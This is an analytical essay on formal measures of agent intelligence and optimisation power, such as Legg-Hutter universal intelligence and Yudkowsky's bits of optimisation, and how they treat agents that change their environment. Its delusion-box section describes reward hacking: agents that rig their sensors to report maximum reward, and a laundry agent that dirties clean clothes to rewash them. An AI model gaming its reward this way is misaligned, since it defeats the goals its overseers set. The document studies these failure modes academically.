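# Measuring intelligence and optimisation power in agents that change their environment

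## What do existing measures of intelligence and optimisation power measure?

Measures of intelligence and optimisation power are meant to quantify how well an agent, whether an animal, a person or a program, achieves its goals. A widely used formal measure of intelligence, from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), scores an agent by its expected reward across a vast range of environments. The usual measure of optimisation power, from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), scores a result by how improbable a result at least that good would have been without optimisation. Both definitions work well for an agent that plays a game with fixed rules, but they become ambiguous when the agent changes the conditions under which it or others will act later, as a settler does by digging a canal.

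### The agent and its environment

Legg and Hutter model an agent and its environment as interacting in a loop. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's present situation is, and the agent responds with an action. The history is the sequence of all observations, rewards and actions so far. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, π, which takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment law, μ, takes the history, including the agent's latest action, and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. The agent can be anything, including a human pushing buttons, but the model places the agent's program outside the environment, while any real machine's program is inside it.

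One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a guessing game. In each cycle, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins are tossed, and it earns a dollar if it is right. It then observes how the coins fell. If the coins are fair, the environment law gives one head a probability of 1/2 and zero and two heads a probability of 1/4 each, so the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are biased, a different law holds, and an agent that keeps count and changes its guess will do better than one that does not. The agent is not told which law it faces. It is not told the goal in words either, because Legg and Hutter do not want to assume that it understands language. It has to learn which guesses earn rewards, much as a dog learns in training.

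An agent's value in an environment, V(π, μ), is its expected total reward over the whole future. This total may be infinite, and the usual solution is to discount later rewards by a constant factor per cycle. But with a factor of 0.95, an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and for every such horizon some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter therefore don't discount, and instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game as described would not qualify, but it would if the prize were half a dollar in the first round and halved each round after that.

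### Universal intelligence

The measure adds up the agent's value over all admissible environments, giving each environment a weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent with policy π. E is the set of environments whose law a computer could calculate and whose rewards total at most 1. These environments can involve chance, because only the probabilities need to be computable. For example, a very short program can calculate the probabilities of coin tosses, even though no program can predict a particular run of them. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment law μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight.

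Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints a given object and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a one-line loop can print. The complexity of a string of coin tosses is almost always about the string's own length, because the chance that some program describes it with a saving of more than k bits is below 2^(−k). Legg and Hutter apply the idea to environments by numbering all the computable laws and taking the complexity of a law's number. Each extra bit of program halves the environment's weight. The programs are prefix-free, meaning that none of them is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to no more than 1 and Υ lies between 0 and 1.

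Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and continues with 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Agents that expect simple regularities score better on average when simple environments have more weight.

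A toy example shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with K = 2 and weight 1/4, and a more complex one with K = 5 and weight 1/32.

| | Value in the simple environment | Value in the complex environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9/4 + 0.2/32 = 0.231 |
| Agent two | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6/4 + 1.0/32 = 0.181 |

Agent one scores higher than agent two, although its plain average is 0.55 and agent two's is 0.8. This happens only because the gap in complexity between the environments is large enough. If the complex environment had K = 3, agent one would score 0.250 and agent two 0.275.

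That sensitivity matters because a figure such as K = 2 has no meaning without a specified machine to run the programs. Switching from one universal machine to another changes every object's complexity by at most a fixed constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that the theory supports statements about how complexity grows for longer and longer strings, but that a bare statement of the form K(a) = b is "not very meaningful". Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for any reasonable machine. Even a constant that is small compared with a long string can matter here, because it appears in an exponent and can reorder the simplest environments, which carry most of the weight. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is unbiased only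 under some constraint on the choice of machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in decisions over many environments, but rejects Occam's razor itself as the basis for weighting them.

No program can compute K in general. Suppose one could. Then a slightly longer program could search for the first number whose complexity is at least a million bits, and print it. But this search program is itself far shorter than a million bits, so the number it prints has a low complexity, a contradiction. A computer can approach K from above by finding shorter and shorter programs, but it cannot in general confirm that it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the universal intelligence measure is only asymptotically computable, and that turning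 it into a practical test takes further work.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly, even without exact scores. An agent that acts at random does badly in most environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very high value in chess, an environment with a small weight, and a low value nearly everywhere else. A simple learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation will beat both. But it will fail in environments that reward only alternating between two actions, because its table doesn't record its own previous action. An agent that remembers two steps back can succeed there.

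Agents that plan ahead rank higher still. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a little in every cycle, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down in the following cycle earns much more. One climb and slide earns over five times as much as two rests. An agent that looks only at the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb, while an agent that adds up the next two rewards climbs. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans for all computable environments at once, giving simpler ones more weight, ranks highest. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) states that AIXI provably maximises the measure, and that approximations of it have learned games such as noughts and crosses and Pacman without being given the rules.

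### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure needs no set of environments. It needs a list of possible outcomes, a ranking of them by the agent's preferences, and a baseline, which is the probability distribution over outcomes that stands for what would have happened without the agent's optimisation. One adds up the baseline probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one achieved, and takes minus the logarithm to base 2:

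optimisation power of outcome x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

A parcel delivered at random to a building with eight rooms has a 1/8 chance of landing in each room. One room is right and the other seven are equally wrong. A courier who brings the parcel to the right room achieves an outcome with a baseline probability of 1/8, which scores −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. If the parcel ends up in a wrong room, all eight rooms are at least as good, so the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 1 and the score is 0. Each further bit means the target is half as large. In an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky equates 20 bits with hitting a target of one in a million.

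Yudkowsky's measure depends only on the order of the outcomes. If the recipient ranked the rooms by distance, with no ties, delivery to the second-best room would score 2 bits and delivery to the fourth-best 1 bit, whether the second-best room was next door or at the far end of the building. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky ignores how much better one outcome is than another because a utility function represents the same preferences if every value is increased by 3 or multiplied by 5. Average utility therefore cannot be used to compare two agents that want different things, so he uses the rarity of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by fixing the scale of reward in advance for all agents.

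The score depends on the choice of baseline. If a caretaker would have taken the parcel to the right room half the time anyway, the same delivery would be worth 1 bit. The score also depends on the preferences attributed to the system. Someone could toss a coin thirty times and then claim that some mind wanted exactly that sequence, which would be worth 30 bits. Yudkowsky guards against this with a description-length test, under which we may credit a system with a goal and a degree of power only if doing so shortens the total description of what we observe, including the description of the goal.

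He also takes a high score to be strong evidence that an optimiser was at work. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the score is a tail probability, like the p-value of a statistical test, and has the same weakness. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, because inferring an optimiser requires knowing how probable the result would be with one present as well as without one.

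### Many environments or one result

The parcel example also fits Legg and Hutter's scheme if the environment gives a reward of 1 for the right room and 0 for any other. A courier who reads the label then has a value of 1, and a courier who picks a room blindly has a value of 1/8. Each value, multiplied by the environment's weight, is one term in the infinite sum Υ, and a courier who can only deliver parcels will have a low Υ for the same reason as Deep Blue.

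Yudkowsky's formula gives the blind courier 3 bits on one day in eight, the same score the skilled courier gets every day, because it measures the result, including any luck. Legg and Hutter exclude luck by taking expected values, and they defend this with an example. A man offers you one banknote after another, and saying "yes" has always got you the money. On the thirteenth note, he will shoot you if you say "yes" again. Someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say "no" and live, but Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer. Yudkowsky allows for a version that scores plans instead of outcomes, based on the share of all possible plans with an expected utility at least as high. Using it requires knowing the agent's utility function and trusting some set of probabilities for what each plan would bring about.

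The two measures also differ in how they treat reward that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Legg and Hutter consider an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Every agent, even a random one, achieves full value there, so the environment adds the same amount to every agent's score on their measure, Υ. On Yudkowsky's measure, all outcomes in this environment rank equally, so no agent can exert any optimisation power. Υ doesn't subtract a baseline, which doesn't matter when comparing two agents but makes a single score hard to interpret.

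### Why optimisation power is not yet intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky agrees that raw optimisation power is not intelligence. He describes intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so the optimisation must also be efficient and work across domains.

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* proposes measuring efficiency by dividing the bits of optimisation by the resources used. Natural selection achieved an enormous number of bits in producing rabbits and butterflies, but it took some 3.85 billion years and, by Yudkowsky's figure, 10^44 experiments. He thinks human engineers with the same resources would have done overwhelmingly better, so he calls evolution stupid by human standards. Hanson replied that dividing by resources made little sense, and that one should study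 output as a function of each input, as economists do with firms. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky concedes that the division was handwaving. He gives the example of one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the minds are probably not equally well designed. At one operation per guess, blind guessing would need about a trillion operations to get 40 bits, so the first mind might be doing nothing clever, but it would need about 10^24 to get 80 bits, far more than the second mind used. The proposal is left with a partial ordering, in which the more intelligent of two agents with the same resources is the one that achieves more, and some pairs cannot be compared.

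The other condition is breadth, which Deep Blue lacks because it can steer a chessboard into a small set of winning positions but can't steer anything else. Yudkowsky gives no formula for combining domains. Legg and Hutter do, but their formula has no term for resources, so a policy scores the same whether it runs on a pocket calculator or a data centre.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised the related difficulty that bits do not track how hard a problem seems. Suppose the task is to output ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. Outputting ten million digits that play as a pleasant song scores fewer bits, because many more strings qualify, but looks far harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy because a human sees the short program at once. A searcher who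 could only submit strings and be told whether each one qualified would find a song sooner. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of rarity, but with it Yudkowsky also concedes Ord's point about intelligence, since how hard a target is to find depends on how the searcher searches as well as on the target's size.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Three quantities from information theory recur in attempts to improve on these measures. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) derives all three from questions about long messages and repeated observations, but the parcel example is enough to explain them.

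Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. In bits, it is H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible values of X. When the parcel is left to chance, the entropy of its location is 8 × (1/8) × 3 = 3 bits. Once the parcel is certain to be in one room, the entropy is 0. This is Shannon entropy, which differs from the physical entropy of heat and gases.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is given by I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose the parcel is equally likely to be in any of the building's eight rooms, with four rooms on each of two floors. Learning the floor reduces the entropy of the room from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information between floor and room is 1 bit. Mutual information is zero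 when the two variables are independent.

KL divergence, which Witten calls relative entropy, measures how far one distribution P departs from another, Q: D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q). If a parcel is certain to reach the right room under P and equally likely to reach any of eight rooms under Q, the divergence is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits. Witten interprets this number as the rate at which evidence against Q accumulates when P is true. After ten correct deliveries, the probability of that record under Q is 2^(−30), about one in a billion. The order of the distributions matters, and here D(Q‖P) is infinite because P gives zero probability to seven rooms that the parcel could reach under Q.

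The fall in entropy, the KL divergence and the optimisation power are different quantities, although all three are 3 bits for the reliable courier. If the courier finds the right room only half the time and otherwise leaves the parcel in one of the other seven at random, the average optimisation power is 1.5 bits, while the KL divergence from chance is about 0.6 bits. If the courier always takes the parcel to the same wrong room, the fall in entropy and the KL divergence from chance are both still 3 bits. The optimisation power is zero, because Yudkowsky's formula for it is the only one of the three that uses a ranking of the rooms.

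## In what sense do these measures assume a static environment?

Legg and Hutter's measure allows the agent to change its environment, so it does not assume a static environment in the sense of one that never changes. The environment's law depends on the whole history, including everything the agent has done so far. If the agent breaks a machine in cycle 10, the law can make that machine useless from cycle 11 onwards. If the agent builds a dam or a tool, every later cycle can depend on it.

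Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to include environments that the agent's actions can change. They criticise the C-Test, an earlier intelligence test by Hernández-Orallo, for being passive, and write that to succeed in the real world one has to be "more than an insightful spectator". The C-Test asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j, and no answer affects what comes later.

### Changing states and changing laws

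Suppose the settler digs a canal that raises a field's chance of getting enough water in a season from 20% to 90%. We can say that the digging replaced one environment law with another, or we can write a single law under which the chance is 90% if the history contains a finished canal and 20% if it doesn't. That single law holds before and after the digging, and only the state changes, from no canal to a canal.

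The same redescription works for any change that follows a computable rule. The laws that apply at different times, together with the rule that selects between them based on the history, form one larger law. If the switch is partly random, the larger law averages over the laws that might now apply, given the history. Even a chess game whose rules change halfway through has fixed rules in this sense, because the full rules include the switch.

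So whether an agent has changed a state or a law depends on how one describes the environment, but the distinction is still useful. The continuation law is the law that governs everything after a given history. Once the canal is there, the continuation law gives the field a 90% chance of water from the outset, and that law is the whole environment for a newcomer to the valley. The original law has not changed, but the newcomer starts in a different environment from the one the settler started in. People who disagree about whether "the environment changed" may be referring to different laws.

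Describing the changing laws as one larger law lowers the environment's weight, because the larger law needs a longer program to specify the component laws and the switching rule. A rule like "if there is a canal" adds few bits, but a switch at an arbitrary moment in the first million cycles typically adds about 20, which divides the weight by about a million. Universal intelligence therefore includes environments that change erratically but gives them very little weight.

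The criticism that these measures assume a static environment applies even less to Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power. His measure doesn't specify a law for how the environment behaves, and an outcome can be a whole history, including changes the agent makes to its environment, such as digging canals. The measure does hold the baseline and the ranking of outcomes fixed.

### What does stay fixed

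In Legg and Hutter's framework, no action can change the agent's own program, because the program lies outside the environment. An environment can take away the agent's tools or ignore its actions, but it can't make the agent forget. To represent a blow to the head that wipes out an agent's memory, the environment law would have to contain a copy of that agent's program and run it on a shortened history. Each agent would then need a different environment, whereas Υ compares all agents on the same environments. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) therefore proposes a separate measure for agents that the environment computes and can modify.

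The law also depends only on the actions an agent has taken, not on its policy. A shopkeeper in such an environment can ban a customer who has stolen, but must treat two customers alike if they have acted identically so far, even if one of them would steal if the lights went out.

Each environment starts with an empty history. Legg and Hutter note that one way of turning their measure into a practical test would require resetting the agent between environments, so that it couldn't cheat by learning how the tester lists them. The weights given to environments are also set independently of the agent's actions. The settler gets credit for the canal through the later harvests in that environment, but the canal doesn't change which other environments count, or how much. Real agents do much to determine which tasks they will face, as when a student chooses easier courses or a company lobbies to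 change the rules of its market.

A whole series of tasks can also count as one environment, in which actions during one task affect the next, so an agent that improves its future tasks does get credit there. But that environment is one term in the sum, with a weight that the agent can't influence. A defender can reply that a measure of intelligence should work this way, because a strong body or an inherited canal is part of the state of the environment and doesn't make the agent more intelligent. That is a good reply if the aim is to compare policies, but it leaves Υ a poor guide to how much an agent will achieve in a world that it has already been reshaping for years.

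The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests measuring how powerful an agent would be in our universe by updating Legg and Hutter's weights on data about that universe. A commenter replied that the agent is supposed to do this updating itself. The proposal would make the score more relevant to the actual world, but the new weights, like the old ones, would not depend on the agent's actions.

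### The delusion box

The measure also treats the reward signal as given. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the universe contains no rewards, and that a reward is an interpretation of the environment's state. If the agent had complete control over its rewards, they write, the framework would become "meaningless", because a perfect agent would give itself the maximum. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to evaluate the state of the environment, but they include it in the environment for simplicity.

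Ring and Orseau formalised this worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They split the environment into an inner environment, which contains the real task, and a delusion box, through which every observation passes on its way to the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program, d, for the box. When the inner environment produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o). At the start, d leaves observations unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to assign a high probability, P, to the existence of a box.

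A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises the reward in its observations, programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle. Let P be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per cycle. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes full reward when there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r is 0.5.

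A goal-seeking agent tries to obtain a certain sequence of observations as soon as possible, so it has the box produce that sequence. Its utility halves with every cycle of delay. If the box can produce the sequence in 3 cycles and obtaining it from the inner environment takes 10, then any P above 2^(−7), or 1 in 128, makes the box the better choice. A prediction-seeking agent, whose utility is the number of observations it predicts correctly, makes the box output something trivially predictable, and so no longer observes the inner environment.

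Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It gains utility by ruling out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing new about the inner environment from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau give arguments for all this rather than full proofs, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an idealised version that already fully knows its environment.

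An environment with a delusion box has a fixed law. It can also belong to the set E over which Υ sums, as long as its rewards shrink so that their total stays within 1, but the score is then hard to interpret. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the inner reward from the observed reward, which is what the agent receives after any tampering. Suppose one agent plays chess honestly and wins half its games, while another loses every game but has rigged its sensor to report wins. Their inner rewards are 0.5 and 0, and their observed rewards are 0.5 and 1. Legg and Hutter's V(π, μ) adds up observed rewards, so the second agent scores higher.

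A tester who knows the environment law could instead add up the inner rewards, meaning those given before the delusion box alters them. This amounts to the separate goal system that Legg and Hutter suggested. But AIXI is one of Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agents, so it would score badly wherever it found a delusion box and would probably no longer maximise the measure. Optimisation power has the same problem if the ranking covers only what the agent observes, but not if it covers outcomes in the world, because an agent that rigs its sensor still loses its chess games.

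Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes changing the agent so that it learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then computes utility from the state of the model. Because the model takes account of what the agent has done to the box, using the box to produce better observations doesn't raise the utility the agent computes for the inner environment. Hibbard supports this with two examples but no general proof. His method also requires some advance knowledge of the environment, because the designer has to specify which features of the model utility depends on before the agent has learned the model. He accepts that the method will not work in arbitrary environments, which limits its value for a measure that averages over all computable ones.

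An agent can also raise its score without tampering with its sensors. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines a laundry agent that is rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes, and so dirties clean ones to wash them again. The agent really does wash the clothes, but it has changed its environment to supply itself with more problems, and V(π, μ) counts every one it solves. Chen treats this as a reason not to define intelligence as reward maximisation. It is also a reason to choose a better reward, such as the number of clean clothes in the cupboard. But Υ includes environments with either kind of reward, and wherever the reward is for washing, dirtying clean clothes raises the score.

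### Changes that cannot be undone

In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen study irreversible change using a "Garden of Eden" environment with one forbidden action. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the start and −1 the first time it takes the forbidden action. All other rewards are 0, so its total reward is 1 if it never takes the forbidden action and 0 if it does.

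An agent that takes the forbidden action with probability 1% in each cycle still has its reward after n cycles with probability 0.99^n. For an agent that takes it with probability 99%, the corresponding probability is 0.01^n. Both tend to zero as n grows, so both agents have a value of exactly 0, although the first is better at avoiding the forbidden action.

The Garden of Eden is normally only one term in Υ, but Alexander and Pedersen construct a reference machine on which an agent's value there determines its whole score. Since they allow negative rewards, every environment has a mirror image in which each reward has the opposite sign. Both agents ignore their rewards, so each gets opposite values in an environment and its mirror image, and the two terms cancel if the environments are equally complex. On the constructed machine, every pair is equally complex except the Garden of Eden, which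 has a complexity of 1 bit, and its mirror image, which has 2. This leaves Υ = (1/2 − 1/4) × V, where V is the agent's value in the garden. V is 0 for both agents, so their universal intelligence is also 0.

To fix this, Alexander and Pedersen keep the whole sequence of scores after 1, 2, 3 and more cycles, instead of only the limit. Mathematicians can use such sequences to construct the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinitely small and infinitely large ones. One sequence counts as larger than another if it is larger at a "majority" of positions, under a fixed choice of which sets of positions are majorities. No finite set of positions is a majority. Here the two sequences are 0.99^n/4 and 0.01^n/4. The first is larger at every position, so the 1% agent now scores higher.

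This ranks the agents correctly but does little else. Alexander and Pedersen prove that their score differs from the ordinary one by less than any positive real number, so the slightest ordinary difference elsewhere in the sum would outweigh it. The infinitely small difference also doesn't show how long each agent lasts, whereas the finite figures do. After 100 cycles, the 1% agent still has its reward with a probability of about 37%, and the 99% agent with a probability of 10^(−200). Agents only run for a finite time, so a score over a stated number of cycles would be more useful in practice. Alexander and Pedersen concede that discounting also removes the paradox (with a discount factor of 0.95, the two values are about 0.84 and 0.05), but they keep rewards undiscounted because they think Legg and Hutter had good reasons for doing so.

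One can fairly object that the reference machine is contrived. Alexander and Pedersen conjecture that similar paradoxes arise on more familiar machines, but they cannot give an example because the infinite sum is too hard to calculate.

Irreversible change causes a more serious difficulty that doesn't depend on an unusual machine. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, and two gardens differ only in which one is forbidden. The agent can find out which garden it is in only by acting, and a wrong first action loses the reward permanently. Its values in the two gardens therefore add up to at most 1, however well it learns. Over this pair, which policy scores higher depends entirely on which garden has more weight. Legg and Hutter state that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, but no general agent can do so in these gardens.

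### Are environments given in advance?

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object to the idea of a ready-made environment. They write that the agent "cannot change the environment – only discover its behavior and respond". The canal example is enough to answer this. They also make a weaker claim, that the agent can change the environment only "within the limits of its givenness". This is true of Legg and Hutter's environments, but it is a limitation only if no fixed law could cover some changes.

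Weinbaum and Veitas object that an environment may contain other intelligent agents, whose responses can't be worked out in advance without knowing their goals, and that these goals may take shape only during the interaction. But Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't require anyone to know the law that governs an environment. If the other agent runs a computable program, including whatever makes its goals develop, a computable law can describe an environment that contains it. The objection does hold for incomputable agents. AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence, is incomputable, so in general no environment in E includes it as an opponent, and AIXI is not tested against an equal.

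Weinbaum and Veitas make a stronger objection when they say that the framework takes the agent's boundary and goals as given. A larger law can include the canal, but something outside that law must still choose the actions. A law could also reward the agent for reaching a goal it had announced, but the reward rule would still be fixed. Weinbaum and Veitas think that intelligence begins earlier, with the formation of problems, and they point to babies, who learn to talk although nothing they say at first is clear. This process, which they call open-ended intelligence, may well be important in how minds develop, but it isn't a rival measure, because nothing can be scored without some standard of success. They accept that the concept becomes harder to formalise as one makes fewer assumptions.

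Chen's paper considers the related idea that an intelligent agent adapts its environment to itself. It compares six definitions of intelligence that could be used to compare humans with AI. One comes from Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the capacity of a system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen reports that 56% of respondents in a survey of experts agreed with this definition, the most popular of nine. Chen also credits Wang with extending adaptation to include changing the environment to suit the agent's desires. By this definition, a settler who plants crops that need little water is adapting, and so is one who digs a canal.

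Chen objects that adaptation is always relative to an environment that is already given, so the definition favours reacting to present conditions over planning for future ones. The objection doesn't apply to universal intelligence, which adds up reward over the whole future. Digging for a season raises the settler's score if it means losing one harvest but improving all the later ones. But universal intelligence gives the two settlers the same score if their crops earn the same reward, even though only one of them has changed what the neighbours will face.

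Wang adds that intelligence beats instinct only in an environment that changes, but not too fast or too radically. In a static environment, instinct is simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one, neither works. An agent that changes its environment a great deal could push it out of the range in which learning is worthwhile. The redescription argument does not help such an agent, because even if a larger fixed law exists, the agent may not have the time or data to learn it.

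Chen's own definition of intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. This can cover digging canals, since the settler has to foresee what the digging will do. But an agent can also improve its predictions by making its surroundings easier to predict, as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does with the delusion box. The requirement to benefit rules this out only if the agent can't tamper with the measure of benefit.

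## Compared with what is an agent's effect measured?

Every score in bits of optimisation power depends on a baseline, and there are several candidates. *Measuring Optimization Power* starts with a count of the possible outcomes. Other candidates are the world without the agent, a default action, a reference agent, and policies or programs drawn at random. The table applies each baseline to a courier who reads the label on a parcel and takes it to the correct room out of eight. The chances in the middle three rows are only illustrative.

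| Baseline | Chance of doing at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform count of the rooms | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| No courier: the parcel stays at the depot unless a neighbour happens to bring it | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| Default action: the courier leaves the parcel with the caretaker | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Reference agent: the courier's usual replacement makes the delivery | 3/4 | 0.4 bits |
| Random policy: a rule that assigns a room at random to each of eight possible labels | 1/8^8 | 24 bits |

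### Counting outcomes

A uniform count requires no knowledge of how the world works, but it depends on how one divides the outcomes. If the list separates "right room, on the table" from "right room, on the floor", two of the nine outcomes are good, and the courier's score falls from 3 bits to 2.2.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives a more extreme case. Suppose the list of outcomes contains one in which the laws of physics hold and a million in which they break in various ways. Anything that prefers the laws to hold is then credited with about 20 bits of optimisation, even though the laws would have held anyway.

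Another commenter objects that a uniform count gives a result the same score wherever it is achieved, even though getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A baseline that reflects how likely a taco is in each place would give the desert taco more bits. The commenter replies that working out this default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". This is a fair objection, because we would need to know how hard a task is before we could choose the baseline that was supposed to measure its difficulty.

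### Absence, inaction and a stand-in

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel assume a default distribution, which they interpret as our beliefs about what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some default action, or even as our beliefs before it acts. The choice among these can change the measured effect. A robot that keeps a room tidy while children play in it has no effect when the room is compared with how it was beforehand, but a large effect when compared with the same afternoon without a robot. An idle robot also differs from no robot, because children can trip over it. Doing nothing is an odd default for a pilot, because letting go of the controls might crash the plane, and ordinary level flight would then score many bits.

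The world without the agent is a natural baseline for the size of an agent's effect, but a poor one for its skill. You would score many bits for picking up a bottle of water beside you, because the bottle won't move into your hand by itself. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world by your ranking and one that gets you a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores far more bits.

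Comparing an agent with a reference agent removes most of this unearned credit, because both face the same buttons and bottles. A commenter on Demski's essay *Meaning and Agency* (2023) judges a friend's competence this way, by imagining what a typical person would do in the friend's situation. But the score then depends partly on the reference agent. A chess program that wins a game scores 10 bits if the reference is a beginner who would have won one time in 1,024, and 1 bit if it is another program that would have won half the time.

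### Random policies and programs

Kosoy and Appel avoid choosing a single stand-in by drawing policies at random. Their *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a theory of agents that are part of the physical world, defines the intelligence of an agent G as

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr[L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(⌜G⌝, G*, ζ)], with π drawn from ξ.

Here G* is the policy that the agent's program implements, and ⌜G⌝ is the program's source code, which identifies the agent within the world. ξ is the baseline, a probability distribution over policies, and ζ is a prior over hypotheses about the world. L is a loss function, so lower is better, and L_pol is the expected loss if this agent followed the given policy. With logarithms to base 2, an agent scores 10 bits if one random policy in 1,024 would do at least as well in its place. This score formalises Yudkowsky's idea of scoring a plan by the share of possible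 plans that are at least as good.

The random policies start in the agent's situation, including its body, tools and money. This partly answers Hanson's objection that wealth also lets people reach unlikely goals, because a random policy would have the same wealth to spend. In the two-button example, half of the random policies that press a button press the better one, so choosing it counts as only 1 bit.

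The formula also counts situations that didn't arise. The courier in the table delivers one parcel, but its policy of following the label would have worked for any of the eight labels. There are 8^8 ways to assign rooms to labels and only one is right for every label, which gives 24 bits. A courier who ignores the labels would score much lower, even if it happened to deliver the parcel to the right room.

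Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for ξ, which makes policies with short programs more likely. A uniform prior would make it too easy to classify objects as agents. Suppose an object makes 1,000 binary choices, and someone credits it with the goal of making exactly those choices. A uniformly random policy would match them with probability 2^(−1000), so even a rock-like object that always outputs 0 would score 1,000 bits. Under a simplicity prior, a policy with complexity K has a probability of at least about 2^(−K), so its score cannot exceed K by more than a constant. Always outputting 0 is a very simple policy, so it scores low for any goal. The courier's score would also fall, because "go to the room on the label" is a short program. If the prior gave that program a probability of 1/64, the courier could score at most 6 bits.

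Because of this ceiling, a short program that plays perfect chess by searching through every possible game can't score much more than its own length, however well it plays. Kosoy has also proposed a notion of complexity that takes into account a program's running time and memory, which would raise the ceiling for such a search. The score also depends on the set of possible actions. If these are whole gestures, a random policy will often pick up the bottle of water, but if they are contractions of single muscles, it almost never will.

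Several other proposals also use random behaviour as a baseline. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* measures how trivial a goal is by how soon a random policy's probability of being in a goal state exceeds a given percentage. It doesn't use the probability of ever reaching the goal because, in many small, finite worlds, a random policy eventually reaches every state.

*Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) compares costs instead of outcomes. Its score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a random walk's cost of reaching the goal to an organism's. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that even simple organisms, such as amoebae following a chemical signal and flatworms regenerating their heads in a barium solution, search from two hundred to a sextillion (10^21) times as efficiently as a random walk, which gives scores from 2.3 to 21. But a random walk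 is a very weak baseline in a large space, and adding irrelevant possibilities to the description of the space would weaken it further, so the highest scores may depend heavily on how one describes the problem.

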